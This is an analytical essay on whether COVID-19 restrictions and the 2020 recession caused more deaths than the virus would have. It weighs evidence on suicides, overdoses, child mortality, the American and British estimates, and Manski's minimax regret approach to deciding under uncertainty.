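Most other rich countries had no early rise in suicides either. In *Suicide numbers during the first 9-15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Pirkis, Gunnell and colleagues (2022) collected monthly counts from 33 countries, or from regions within them. They projected each place's earlier trend and compared it with the suicides from April 2020. Most places had no more suicides than expected, and counts were lower than expected in more places than they were higher. The main exception among rich countries was Japan, where suicides fell for about three months and then rose.

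Pirkis and colleagues also found that COVID-19 deaths, the strictness of restrictions and the amount of economic support did not explain the differences between countries, though their measure of support was crude. They found somewhat more increases in suicides in the places with 10 to 15 months of data than at nine months. Later research suggests that restrictions may have postponed suicides. *Shifting Distribution and Lethality Profile of Suicide Methods in Türkiye* (2026) reports that suicides rebounded in France after the restrictions ended and exceeded the expected number in Germany outside the lockdown periods.

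### Overdoses, alcohol and traffic

Overdose deaths did rise by the "tens of thousands" that Azar predicted, whatever the cause. About 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2019 and nearly 110,000 in 2022, the peak year in Fortune's (2026) figures. Case and Deaton were wrong to think such a rise highly unlikely. They may still have been right that unemployment has little to do with overdose deaths, which had been climbing since the 1990s as heroin and then illicit fentanyl spread.

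The timing supports them. American unemployment was below 4% for most of 2022, when overdose deaths peaked. Unemployment edged up over the next three years, yet deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024 and by another 14% in 2025, to 69,973, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). That is about the same as in 2019 (Stobbe, *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025*, 2026). The timing doesn't entirely rule out the downturn as a cause, because a recession can lead someone to start using drugs and die from them years later. But changes in the drug supply are a simpler explanation for such a large rise and fall.

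Deaths caused directly by alcohol rose from about 39,000 in 2019 to 54,000 in 2021, then fell to about 48,000 by 2023. Heavy drinking had declined in earlier recessions, so this rise is hard to predict from them. Isolation, stress and closed treatment services are possible reasons.

Road deaths fell at first, as they usually do in recessions. In Nebraska, for example, they were 21% lower in the early months of 2020 than a year earlier. But across 2020 and 2021, US road deaths were well above trend, even though Americans had driven much less at the start of the pandemic. Ruhm told the podcast A Health Podyssey (2022) that people seemed to be driving faster and more dangerously. National road deaths peaked at about 43,000 in 2021 and had fallen to about 39,000 by 2024.

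Deaths from accidents, homicide and suicide combined were substantially below their predicted level in April 2020, according to *Initial economic damage from the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (2020). April was the worst month for jobs, so if sudden unemployment quickly caused many violent deaths, they should have appeared then.

### Heart disease and cancer

Recessions usually lower deaths from heart disease, but these deaths rose in 2020 and 2021. In Li and colleagues' analysis, deaths involving ischaemic heart disease, the kind that causes most heart attacks, were between 8% and 15% above trend. Among men, the number of these deaths for which doctors gave COVID-19 as the underlying cause equalled more than half of the excess. Some of the remaining excess deaths may also have been due to undiagnosed COVID-19. Others were probably deaths of people who had chest pains but were afraid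 to go to hospital.

Cancer deaths barely rose. COVID-19 was the underlying cause in more than half of the small excess, so most of it consists of cancer patients whom the virus killed. Missed screening could still prove harmful, because a tumour that a doctor would have found in 2020 may take many years to kill. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 619,876 cancer deaths in 2024 and 622,832 in 2025, a rise of 0.5%. In an ageing population, a rise that small does not indicate a wave of late diagnoses, though a few thousand deaths could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

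### Ruhm's split between pandemic and recession

Ruhm tried to separate the effect of unemployment from everything else. Ruhm (2022), in *Pandemic And Recession Effects On Mortality In The US*, covers March 2020 to February 2021. The "recession effect" is the change in deaths that the rise in unemployment predicts, given the experience of recent decades. The "pandemic effect" is the rest, which includes the virus itself, strained hospitals and changes in people's behaviour. ThinkAdvisor's *COVID-19 Unemployment Saved Lives Early On* (2022) gives the figures:

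702,800 (pandemic effect) − 37,800 (recession effect) = 665,000 excess deaths

By this estimate, nearly 40,000 more Americans would have died over the twelve months if unemployment had not risen. Unemployment averaged about 8.5%, five percentage points higher than in February 2020, and the country would normally have had about 2.9 million deaths. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment therefore corresponds to about 0.26% fewer deaths, half the effect Ruhm found for the 1970s and 1980s.

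The estimate that the recession prevented 37,800 deaths is a prediction based on past recessions. Traffic shows this most clearly. Ruhm's method predicts fewer road deaths in a recession, but road deaths rose, and the method attributes the whole difference to the pandemic. If the recession had really caused 30,000 deaths, as the San Francisco team projected, the recorded total would still be 665,000, but the pandemic effect would be 635,000 instead of 702,800. Ruhm's calculation therefore can't test whether the 2020 recession saved lives, because it assumes that the old relationship between recessions and deaths still held.

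Ruhm acknowledged that it was debatable how well evidence from earlier downturns fitted 2020, but argued that the comparison with the virus did not depend on it. Even if the estimated effect of the recession had the wrong sign and should have been five times as large, the recession would have caused 190,000 deaths, far fewer than the pandemic. This is a sound reply to the claim that the downturn killed more Americans than the virus in 2020, but it doesn't cover deaths in later years.

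### Mulligan and the non-COVID deaths

Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Robert Arnott, an investment manager, put more of the blame on the response to the virus. In *Non-Covid Excess Deaths, 2020-21* (2022), they estimated that from April 2020 to the end of 2021, Americans' deaths from causes other than COVID-19 exceeded earlier trends by 97,000 a year.

| Cause | Deaths above trend per year |
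|---|---|
| Heart disease and hypertension | 32,000 |
| Diabetes or obesity | 12,000–15,000 |
| Drugs | 12,000–15,000 |
| Alcohol | 12,000–15,000 |
| Homicide and motor vehicles | almost 10,000 |
| Other causes | 18,000 |

Ruhm's count of excess deaths not attributed directly to the virus is similar, at about 107,000. *Excess Deaths in the United States During the First Year of COVID-19* (Ruhm, 2021) estimated 646,514 excess deaths and attributed 83.4% of them directly to the virus. The two economists disagree about why the remaining people died.

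Mulligan and Arnott asked in their subtitle whether the deaths were "collateral damage of policy choices", but by January 2023 they were calling the steps taken against the virus deadly, in an article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Non-covid Excess Deaths* (2023). Their best evidence is the age of the dead. COVID-19 overwhelmingly killed old people, but the non-COVID excess was about equally large at ages 18–44, 45–64 and over 65. Undiagnosed infections can't explain most of the excess among young adults, who died largely of drugs, alcohol, violence and accidents. Li and colleagues found COVID-19 listed on few of the death certificates for such deaths.

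But deaths that the virus didn't cause directly weren't necessarily caused by policy, let alone by a recession. Fear, grief and isolation would have affected people even without restrictions, and fentanyl was spreading anyway. A follow-up for the Committee to Unleash Prosperity (2023) reports that non-COVID excess mortality continued through 2022 "essentially unchanged", and presents this as a growing toll. This persistence also weakens the link to restrictions and unemployment, since nearly all of the restrictions had ended by then and the job market had recovered. To defend the link, Mulligan and Arnott would have to argue that the harm from 2020 was lasting, which is plausible for addiction but less so for homicide or car crashes.

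### Why the causes are hard to separate

Deaths at home are the best evidence that doctors missed many COVID-19 deaths. In hospitals, where staff tested patients routinely, deaths attributed to COVID-19 as the underlying cause accounted for more than 90% of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At home, they accounted for about 16% of excess deaths among men and 13% among women, although deaths there were also about 20% above trend. This gap suggests that the official figures for COVID-19 deaths were too low, at least outside hospitals, although Mulligan and Arnott argue that they were too high.

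Some of that gap has causes other than undiagnosed infection. Some people stayed at home with a heart attack because they feared catching the virus in hospital. Others who died at home would normally have died in a nursing home or hospice. The share of Americans who died in such places fell from 26.6% in 2019 to 20.0% in 2021, so some of the "excess" at home reflects a change in where people died, rather than additional deaths. If nobody tested the patient, a death certificate can't show whether the cause was a missed infection or delayed care.

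Ruhm found that earlier researchers had often set the baseline of expected deaths too low. This error inflates only the non-COVID part of the excess, because the count of COVID-19 deaths comes from death certificates. If a baseline of 2.9 million deaths is 2% too low, it overstates the non-COVID total by about 59,000, more than half of the 107,000.

Even a perfect count would be a poor test of how recessions usually affect mortality, because governments replaced much of the lost income. The US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from late March to July 2020 and sent cheques to most households, and Americans' total disposable income rose that year. Most people who lost their jobs in April 2020 were also on temporary layoff, unlike the displaced men in Pennsylvania. Low mortality in 2020 is therefore compatible with the view that a recession without such support causes deaths.

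It is too early to tell whether the 2020 recession will cause deaths many years later. Americans who started work around 1982 had no clear rise in deaths until their mid-thirties, an age that school leavers of 2020 will reach around 2036. The age-adjusted American death rate in 2025 was 689.2 per 100,000, the lowest ever recorded. The long-run projection by Bianchi and colleagues could still be right, because they expected most of the additional deaths after the first five years. Until then they expected about 24,000 a year, less than 1% of American deaths, so the death rate could have fallen to a record low even if those deaths occurred.

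### Places with few infections

Data from Australia and New Zealand avoid some of these problems. Both countries closed their borders and imposed strict lockdowns. Melbourne had spent 262 days in lockdown by October 2021. By the end of that year, about 2,200 people had died of COVID-19 in Australia and about 50 in New Zealand, so undiagnosed infections and overwhelmed hospitals can't have contributed much to total deaths. The table uses registered deaths from the two national statistics offices.

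| Country | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, deaths | 169,300 | 161,300 | 171,500 |
| Australia, per 1,000 people | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| New Zealand, deaths | 34,300 | 32,600 | 34,900 |
| New Zealand, per 1,000 people | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

Death rates in both countries fell by 6% to 7% in 2020 and returned to about their previous level in 2021. Both populations were ageing, which should have pushed the rates up, and the World Health Organization estimated that each country had fewer deaths than expected over the two years combined.

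Suicides did not surge either. *Suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) reports that suicides per 100,000 people fell from 13.1 to 11.5 in New Zealand and from 10.7 to 9.9 in Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne. In Queensland, which had far fewer days of lockdown, the rate rose slightly, from 14.4 to 14.7.

The recession probably caused little of the fall in deaths. Unemployment rose by about two percentage points in Australia and one in New Zealand. If deaths fall by the usual 0.5% for each point, that implies a fall of at most about 1%, not 6% or 7%. The near-disappearance of influenza while borders were closed is a better explanation, particularly as 2019 had been a bad influenza year in Australia.

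The two countries are therefore good evidence that lockdowns and a short downturn with strong government support need not raise total deaths within two years. They can't show what would happen in a long recession, or in a country that could not afford wage subsidies. The fall in influenza deaths could also have offset a small number of deaths from the recession. The comparison ends in 2022, when both countries let the virus spread and total deaths rose sharply.

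Case and Deaton made a similar comparison within the United States in the spring of 2020. West Virginia had 74 COVID-19 deaths at the time and Montana had 17. Both states had closed businesses and had fewer deaths than expected. This evidence was weaker because it covered only a few months and death certificates from the latest weeks were still arriving.

### Child deaths and hunger in poor countries

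The most alarming forecasts for poor countries were about children. In May 2020, Timothy Roberton and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published scenarios for 118 low- and middle-income countries in *The Lancet Global Health*. They assumed that families would lose access to health services such as vaccination and pneumonia treatment, and that more children would become dangerously thin for their height, a condition called wasting. They then estimated the resulting deaths using a standard model of how much each service reduces deaths.

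In the mildest scenario, use of services falls by 10% to 19%, wasting rises by a tenth, and an additional 253,500 children under five die in six months. In the most severe, use of services falls by 39% to 52%, wasting rises by half, and the additional deaths reach 1,157,000. Wasting accounts for only about a fifth of the additional deaths, so the estimates mainly measure the effect of clinics closing or families staying away, and provide little evidence about lost income on its own.

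United Nations estimates show no sign of a toll near the upper figure of 1,157,000 additional deaths of children under five, which would have raised the 2019 total by 22%. Successive UN reports put deaths in this age group at 5.2 million in 2019, 5.0 million in both 2020 and 2021, 4.9 million in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2023. Most countries with usable data for 2020 had no unexpected rise in child mortality.

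The mildest scenario is harder to rule out, because it would have raised the annual total by only 5% and the UN figures are uncertain by several hundred thousand deaths. Many of the poorest countries don't register most deaths, so the UN largely extended earlier trends for them, and its estimates could miss a pandemic effect. A later study of 18 countries by Ahmed and colleagues used clinic records to measure how far the use of services had fallen. It estimated about 110,000 additional child deaths between March 2020 and June 2021, a rise of 3.6%. Roberton's scenarios had implied rises of 10% to 45% while the disruption lasted. But Ahmed and colleagues also used a model to estimate the deaths caused by missed care, rather than counting them.

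Forecasts of hunger were too high for 2020 but correctly predicted an increase. In April 2020, the World Food Programme warned that the number of acutely hungry people could almost double to 265 million by the end of the year. The 2021 international report on food crises counted 155 million in 55 countries for 2020. The number rose to 193 million in 2021 and 258 million in 2022, partly because the reports covered more people and partly because of wars, including the one in Ukraine. The estimated share of young children with wasting stayed close to 7%, though the pandemic had stopped many of the surveys that measure it.

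Suicide data from poorer countries are less reassuring than those from rich ones. *Suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the rate per 100,000 rose from 18.9 to 25.2 in Nepal and from 3.8 to 6.1 in Thailand. Pirkis and colleagues found more suicides than expected in parts of India and Iran. But they had no data from any low-income country, and their sample from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh contained just 38 suicides in three years.

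## The two kinds of estimate set against each other

To compare the two tolls fairly, researchers need to estimate both for the same country and period. *Lives saved and lost in the first six month* (Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues, 2022) did this for the United States from March to August 2020. It estimated that the response to the virus saved between 866,350 and 1,711,150 lives, and that the downturn would cause between 57,922 and 245,055 deaths. These ranges are far apart, but both depend on assumptions that other researchers reject. Under some alternative assumptions, the downturn would reduce deaths overall.

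### How Yakusheva and colleagues counted both tolls

For the virus, they multiplied the American population by a herd-immunity threshold of 60% to 70% and an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 0.53% to 0.82%. They then subtracted the 183,050 people who had died of COVID-19 by 31 August, according to official records:

330 million × 0.60 × 0.0053 − 183,050 = 866,350

330 million × 0.70 × 0.0082 − 183,050 = 1,711,150

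For the recession, they divided the lost output by the highest and lowest published values of the cost per induced death:

$2.23 trillion ÷ $38.5 million = 57,922

$2.23 trillion ÷ $9.1 million = 245,055

The top of the virus range is only twice the bottom, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The IFR range of 0.53% to 0.82% is the confidence interval for an average of many studies, and the rate in any one country can easily fall outside it. In the University of Michigan's *Coronavirus quarantine*, Yakusheva gave wider ranges for an earlier version of the work, with 500,000 to 2.7 million lives saved and 50,400 to 323,000 lost.

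The calculation also attributes every death avoided and all the lost output to policy, although many people would have stayed at home without orders. Yakusheva and colleagues acknowledge this, but they can't tell which way allowing for voluntary caution would shift the balance, because it would shrink both tolls.

### Changing the assumptions

The table below recalculates each toll with different inputs. The sceptics' values come from the narrative review *COVID-19*, which favours an IFR of 0.23% and a herd-immunity threshold of 20% to 40%. An uncontrolled epidemic would infect 89% to 96% of the population at the values of R0 that correspond to herd-immunity thresholds of 60% to 70%.

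One row of the table for the recession is based on the finding that death rates fall by about 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. American unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019 and 8.1% in 2020, a rise of 4.4 points, and about 2.85 million Americans died in 2019. Multiplying 4.4 by 0.5% and by 2.85 million gives about 63,000 fewer deaths in 2020. The range comes from the interval that Finkelstein and colleagues estimated for the Great Recession, a fall of 0.21% to 0.79% per point.

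| Toll | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved from the virus | As published | 866,000 to 1.71 million |
| Lives saved from the virus | IFR of 0.23% | 272,000 to 348,000 |
| Lives saved from the virus | IFR of 0.23%, 20–40% infected | −31,000 to 121,000 |
| Lives saved from the virus | Published IFR, 89–96% infected | 1.38 to 2.41 million |
| Deaths from the recession | As published | 58,000 to 245,000 |
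| Deaths from the recession | $111 million per death | 20,000 |
| Deaths from the recession | Lower mortality as unemployment rises | −99,000 to −26,000 |
| Deaths from the recession | Bianchi and colleagues' projection over 15 years | 180,000 to 1.84 million |

Negative numbers appear on both sides of the table, but only those for the recession are credible. With the sceptics' lowest values, an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed 152,000 Americans, fewer than had already died by August 2020 despite the restrictions, so those values must be wrong for the United States. Broughel and Kotrous cite a blood survey that found about 23.6 million American adults had been infected by July 2020. With 160,802 deaths by 1 August, that implies an IFR of about 0.7%, three times the sceptics' value. Even with the sceptics' higher threshold, a complete epidemic would have killed only 304,000 Americans,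 but Ruhm's figures imply that the virus had directly killed about 539,000 by the end of February 2021.

A count of deaths cannot rule out the negative recession toll in the same way. That estimate relies on comparing places, so it would miss harm that affected the whole country equally. A nationwide rise of 2.2% in death rates would have cancelled out the 63,000 averted deaths. The negative estimate also covers one year, while Bianchi and colleagues' covers fifteen, so both could be right if deaths fall at first and rise later.

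The recession's toll could therefore be anything from about 100,000 lives saved to 1.84 million lost. The upper end exceeds the published number of lives saved from the virus, so we can't refute the claim that the downturn would kill more people from the figures alone. But the claim holds only if the toll is at the top of a tenfold interval from a model with doubtful causal assumptions, and if restrictions caused the whole downturn.

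### Lives or life-years

Yakusheva and colleagues also made the comparison in life-years, adjusted so that a year in poor health counts for less than a healthy one. They estimated that the response to the virus saved 4.9 to 9.7 million of these years and that the recession caused the loss of 2.1 to 8.9 million. They called the net effect unclear because the ranges overlap.

Whether the two ranges overlap depends on who dies in a recession. Each COVID-19 death was counted as 5.64 adjusted years lost, and each recession death as 36.1. The larger figure assumes that a typical recession victim is 37.9 years old, the median age of all Americans, and would otherwise have lived to 78.7. But few people die at 38. If hardship raises death rates by the same percentage at every age, most of the additional deaths will be among much older people. The ranges stop overlapping if each recession victim loses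 fewer than about 20 adjusted years.

*Direct and Indirect Impacts*, the July 2020 paper by four British government bodies, estimated these losses. Its figures work out at about 10 years of life for each person the virus killed and 13 for each recession death in the second to fifth years. Later recession deaths account for about 31 years each, because the paper expected them among people who were 15 to 24 during the downturn. These years are not adjusted for health. If each virus death took 10 years, Yakusheva and colleagues' death tolls imply that the response saved at least 9 million years of life. The recession would take at most 7.6 million, even if every victim lost 31 years. Ten years may be too many for the virus, because its victims were often frailer than other people their age, but 36 is also a poor guess for the recession.

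Some of the disagreement is ethical. Yakusheva preferred to count lives because counting years of life always values an older person's life less than a younger one's, which she called "frankly, age-discriminatory". Ari Joffe, a children's intensive-care doctor at the University of Alberta who wrote *COVID-19*, argues that a year of healthy life should count equally whoever lives it. He cites an experiment about giving a hospital's last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who arrived first. Of the participants who were asked to imagine an even chance of being either patient, 67% found this acceptable, compared with 53% of the others.

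The experiment supports counting years of life when two patients need the same machine, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a death this month against one that might happen in twenty years.

### Joffe's opposite balance

Joffe had supported lockdowns at first, but by February 2021 he concluded that they did at least five to ten times as much harm as COVID-19 could. His estimate of what lockdowns could save covers the whole world:

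7.8 billion people × 50% infected × 0.3% IFR = 11.7 million deaths

He assumed that each person who died lost five healthy years, or 58.5 million in total. He then converted these into "wellbeing years", each equal to one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A healthy person typically scores 8, and someone indifferent between living and dying scores about 2, so a healthy year counts as six wellbeing years. The total loss is about 360 million wellbeing years.

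His inputs for the virus are lower than Yakusheva and colleagues', but not absurd. He expected an uncontrolled epidemic to kill 0.15% of the world's people, while they expected it to kill 0.32% to 0.57% of Americans. The world's population is younger than America's, and the *Lancet* analysis put the median country's IFR at 0.314% at the start of 2021, close to the 0.3% he used.

The unit of measurement makes a much larger difference. Harm of five to ten times 360 million wellbeing years is 1.8 to 3.6 billion, which the world would lose if everyone's life satisfaction fell by a quarter to half a point for a year. Loneliness, closed schools and lost work could plausibly lower it that much without killing anyone. Joffe's conclusion is therefore mainly about people's quality of life, and it doesn't contradict the finding that the virus would have killed more Americans than the recession.

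It also assumes that lockdowns caused harm that the pandemic might have caused anyway. Joffe's list of harms includes the projection of 1.16 million additional child deaths in poorer countries, though later United Nations figures show no sign of a rise that large. He also thought that lockdowns might only be "delaying the inevitable", partly because developing a new vaccine had always taken at least four years. But Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 two months before his article appeared, and a delay could save the life of anyone who avoided infection until they were vaccinated.

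### Three British estimates in one year

British officials estimated deaths from both the epidemic and the recession three times in 2020. The Department of Health and Social Care wrote *Initial estimates of Excess Deaths from COVID-19* (2020) with three other government bodies. It appeared on 8 April, and the same four bodies followed it with the July paper and the December update. All three count a virus death only if the person would otherwise have lived for at least another year. The April figures cover the United Kingdom and the July figures cover England.

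| Toll | April | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, with restrictions | 41,000–45,000 in six months | 67,000 by March 2021 | About 120,000 by March 2021 |
| Virus, without restrictions | 420,000–470,000, plus perhaps a million patients without hospital care | 439,000, plus up to a million patients without hospital care | 173,000 more than with restrictions, in three months |
| Recession | A few thousand fewer if mild, 600–12,000 more a year if deep | 4,500 fewer in the first year, then 33,000 more | About 40,000 over up to 50 years |

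The estimates of deaths from the virus kept rising because the epidemic continued to kill people. The April paper used a "reasonable worst case" of almost 50,000 deaths in six months, before subtracting those who would have died within the year. By 26 June, after about three months, registrars in England and Wales alone had recorded 49,607 deaths involving COVID-19. The July paper assumed that deaths would stay level, but by December a second wave had made that assumption out of date too.

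The recession estimates changed between April and December because officials changed their methods; nobody counted recession deaths during that time. In April, officials used the link between GDP and deprivation to estimate that a deep, lasting slump would cause 3,800 additional deaths a year. They measured deprivation with an index of how poor each area is in income, jobs and other respects. In July, a similar method gave 17,000 a year. The December update left out short-term effects, which removed the fall in deaths during the first year.

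The estimate of an additional million deaths without restrictions is also weak. Officials assumed that once hospitals were full, everyone who needed critical care and 60% of those who needed an ordinary bed would die. They stated that doctors had not verified these rates, which together imply an infection fatality rate of about 4%. The estimate also assumes that people would carry on as normal while hospitals turned patients away. Even without those deaths, the July paper estimates that restrictions prevented about 380,000. At 17,000 deaths a year, a slump would have to last 22 years to kill as many people.

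In the July paper, officials put the harm from the lockdown and the recession at about 950,000 healthy years lost to illness and death, compared with 570,000 for the virus. The second figure is the harm the virus would do despite the restrictions, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the restrictions did more harm than good. That requires comparing the harm they caused with the harm they prevented, which the paper put at about 2.5 million healthy years from virus deaths alone, even if every patient could get a hospital bed.

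The July figures imply a net toll from the recession of about 500 deaths per million people in England, which is within Yakusheva and colleagues' range of roughly 180 to 740 per million for the United States. Bianchi and colleagues' central estimate, also for the United States, is much higher, at about 2,700 per million. They used the long-run link between unemployment and death rates to project deaths across the whole population, whereas the British long-term estimate counted deaths only among people who were young in 2020.

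### How much of the downturn policy caused

Restrictions are not fully to blame for any of these recession tolls if people would have stopped shopping and travelling anyway. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of restrictions from that of people's own choices, using mobile-phone records of customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020.

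Governments imposed stay-at-home orders when the virus was spreading, which was also when people were most afraid. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without orders suggests that the orders had an enormous effect, but it also picks up the effect of fear. To separate the two, Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same local area but under different rules. For example, the towns of Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport, in neighbouring Iowa, was not.

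Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only about 7 of those points. The result was almost the same whether the neighbouring place never had an order or only adopted one later. Visits fell by 8% when the orders began and rose by about 5% when governments lifted them. Customers also avoided busy shops more than quiet ones, and stayed away more where more local people had died, which suggests they feared infection.

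If the orders caused 7/60 of the lost output, they also caused 7,000 to 29,000 of the deaths in Yakusheva and colleagues' recession toll. To prevent more deaths than they caused, the orders would have needed to prevent only about 3% of the virus deaths at the low end of the published range. Gupta and colleagues, whom Goolsbee and Syverson also cite, attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though they could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. At 60%, the deaths due to policy rise to between 35,000 and 147,000, and the share of virus deaths that policy would have needed to prevent rises to 17%.

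Comparing neighbours could mislead here too. If an order in Illinois also alarmed people across the river in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides and the study would count that shared fall as voluntary caution. Visit counts also leave out factories and miss the extra spending of people who shopped less often but spent more each time. The true share is probably higher than a tenth, but even the larger estimate leaves a substantial part of the slump to other causes.

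An early economic model assumed much less voluntary caution. Kellogg Insight's *Containing COVID-19 Will Devastate the Economy* (2020) describes this model, by Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt, in which people decide how much to work and shop during an epidemic. Without government action, it projected only a small recession but several million American deaths. People in the model protected themselves but ignored the risk of infecting others, so they cut back too little on work and shopping.

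The phone data suggest that real people cut back far more than the people in the model did. If so, without restrictions the recession would have been deeper than the model predicted, and fewer people would have died from the virus. The restrictions would then have prevented fewer deaths and added less to the recession than the model implies. Neither study shows how much the orders themselves reduced infections.

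### The five tests applied

Whether deaths rise or fall is much more certain for epidemics than for recessions. An uncontrolled epidemic of a deadly virus adds deaths, and the only dispute is over how many. For recessions in rich countries, most comparisons between places show fewer deaths in the short run, while studies of displaced workers and of young people entering the job market show more deaths later. The direction is clearer in poor countries, where most evidence points to more deaths.

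If nobody reacts to the epidemic, the inputs in the table that pass the check against recorded deaths give between 1.05 million and 2.6 million American deaths, a ratio of about two and a half to one. Uncertainty about how people would react could easily widen that ratio by another factor of four in the first year. The recession estimates include zero, so the ratio of highest to lowest isn't meaningful. Even among the positive estimates, the highest is about 90 times the lowest.

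Different methods agreed well on the risk of death at a given age. Chinese case records and evacuation flights gave death rates within a factor of two of those from later antibody surveys. The methods agreed much less on how many people had been infected, as the estimates for Manaus show.

Recessions can harm a man who loses his job and help a pensioner who breathes cleaner air, which explains much of the disagreement about their effect on deaths. But the long-run rise in deaths that Bianchi and colleagues projected conflicts with Finkelstein and colleagues' results for the Great Recession. A harmful effect on the whole country could reconcile the two, but nobody has measured one.

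Neither kind of estimate has a good record over long periods. The prediction of 96,000 Swedish deaths by July 2020 was 17 times too high. Forecasts of American deaths a few weeks ahead were much more accurate, especially when researchers combined several models. Recession forecasts have had no similar short-term success. Suicides fell in 2020, when many experts expected them to rise. Overdose deaths rose as predicted, but probably because of fentanyl rather than the recession. Most of the deaths in the largest recession estimates would occur after 2025, so those estimates are still largely untested.

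2020 was unusual for both fields. Epidemiologists still knew that infections spread from person to person, but they had little evidence on how hundreds of millions of frightened people would behave. Economists had to apply results from ordinary recessions to one in which governments replaced lost wages, most layoffs were temporary and patients avoided hospitals. The July paper rated its own medium-term and long-term recession estimates as having low robustness for this reason. The unusual conditions weaken the epidemic estimates less, because the spread of infection, which causes the deaths, works as it did in earlier outbreaks.

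### The best case for each side

One argument for trusting the epidemic estimates more is that nobody disputes the mechanism behind them. Infected people pass on the virus, a known share of those infected die, and the number of people who can still catch it sets an upper limit on deaths. Modellers also find out quickly when an input is wrong. British officials learned within three months that their April worst case was too low, and by the summer of 2020 blood surveys had ruled out the lowest American fatality rates. An economist's 2020 forecast of deaths in 2035 cannot yet be checked in this way.

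There is also a reasonable case that the evidence on recessions was more certain. In March 2020, estimates of the IFR relied on a few weeks of data from one country, and one of the most influential depended on six positive tests among airline passengers. Economists had decades of death certificates, and studies in many rich countries had found similar results. The interval for the Great Recession, 0.21% to 0.79% fewer deaths for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, is proportionally about as wide as the 0.4% to 1.4% that Ferguson and colleagues gave for the IFR.

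*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) also supports this view. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, worked with Francesca Molinari to find out what testing data alone could establish under weak assumptions. They assumed that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people, and they allowed for errors in the swab tests. Under these assumptions, between 1.7% and 61.8% of New Yorkers could have been infected by 24 April 2020, and the infection fatality rate could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 4.9%. For Italy, the rate could have been between 0.1% and 7.7%.

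These bounds leave out other evidence, such as the evacuation flights, so they overstate the uncertainty at the time. But they show how much of the apparent precision in early estimates came from assumptions.

The long record of recession deaths is most reliable on what happens in the first few years in rich countries, where it mostly points to fewer deaths. So anyone in 2020 who expected the recession to kill more people than the virus had to rely on long-run projections or on formulas that convert income into deaths, and the evidence for these is much thinner. More years of data also don't help much if the next recession works differently from the earlier ones.

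### Manski's advice on choosing under uncertainty

Manski criticises both fields for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. He objects that Report 9 recommended suppressing the virus without estimating the economic costs. He also criticises economists who combined epidemic and economic models for doing little to show that their models were realistic, because a policy that is best in an imagined scenario may be far from best in reality.

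Economists usually recommend the policy with the best expected outcome, which requires a probability for each possibility. Manski mostly uses the minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have. A government following the rule works out the largest regret each policy could cause and chooses the policy with the smallest.

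Suppose, using the stress-test figures, that officials in the spring of 2020 consider two possibilities. In one, restrictions save 870,000 people from the virus and cause 60,000 recession deaths. In the other, restrictions save 120,000 people and cause 245,000 recession deaths.

| Policy | Regret if the virus is the greater danger | Regret if the recession is the greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 125,000 |
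| Don't restrict | 810,000 | 0 |

The largest possible regret is 125,000 deaths with restrictions and 810,000 without them, so the rule favours restrictions. But if officials replace the 245,000 recession deaths with 1.84 million, the top of Bianchi and colleagues' interval, the regret from restricting rises to 1.72 million and the rule favours doing nothing. Officials therefore have to decide whether that outcome is credible enough to include, even though they don't have to give it a probability.

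*Epidemic responses under uncertainty* reaches a firmer conclusion with a different economic model. A cautious government adopts stricter measures when it is unsure how dangerous the disease is, and looser ones when it is unsure of their economic cost. On balance the measures become stricter, because an epidemic can grow out of control and its deaths are permanent, while economic damage is more temporary. That reasoning is sound for lost output but weaker for deaths caused by a recession, since those are permanent too.

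Manski proposes "adaptive diversification". A government would assign different policies to different places at random, much as an investor spreads money across assets, and then shift towards the policy that worked better. In the example above, restricting 87% of districts would lower the largest possible regret to about 108,000 deaths, less than it would be if either policy were applied everywhere.

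This arithmetic treats each district as separate, but a virus spreads from districts without restrictions to those with them. Many people would also object to a government choosing by lottery which towns to close. Even if officials overcame both problems, they would learn much more about deaths from the epidemic than about deaths from the recession. Differences in infections would appear within weeks, while the men laid off in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s were still dying at higher rates 20 years later.
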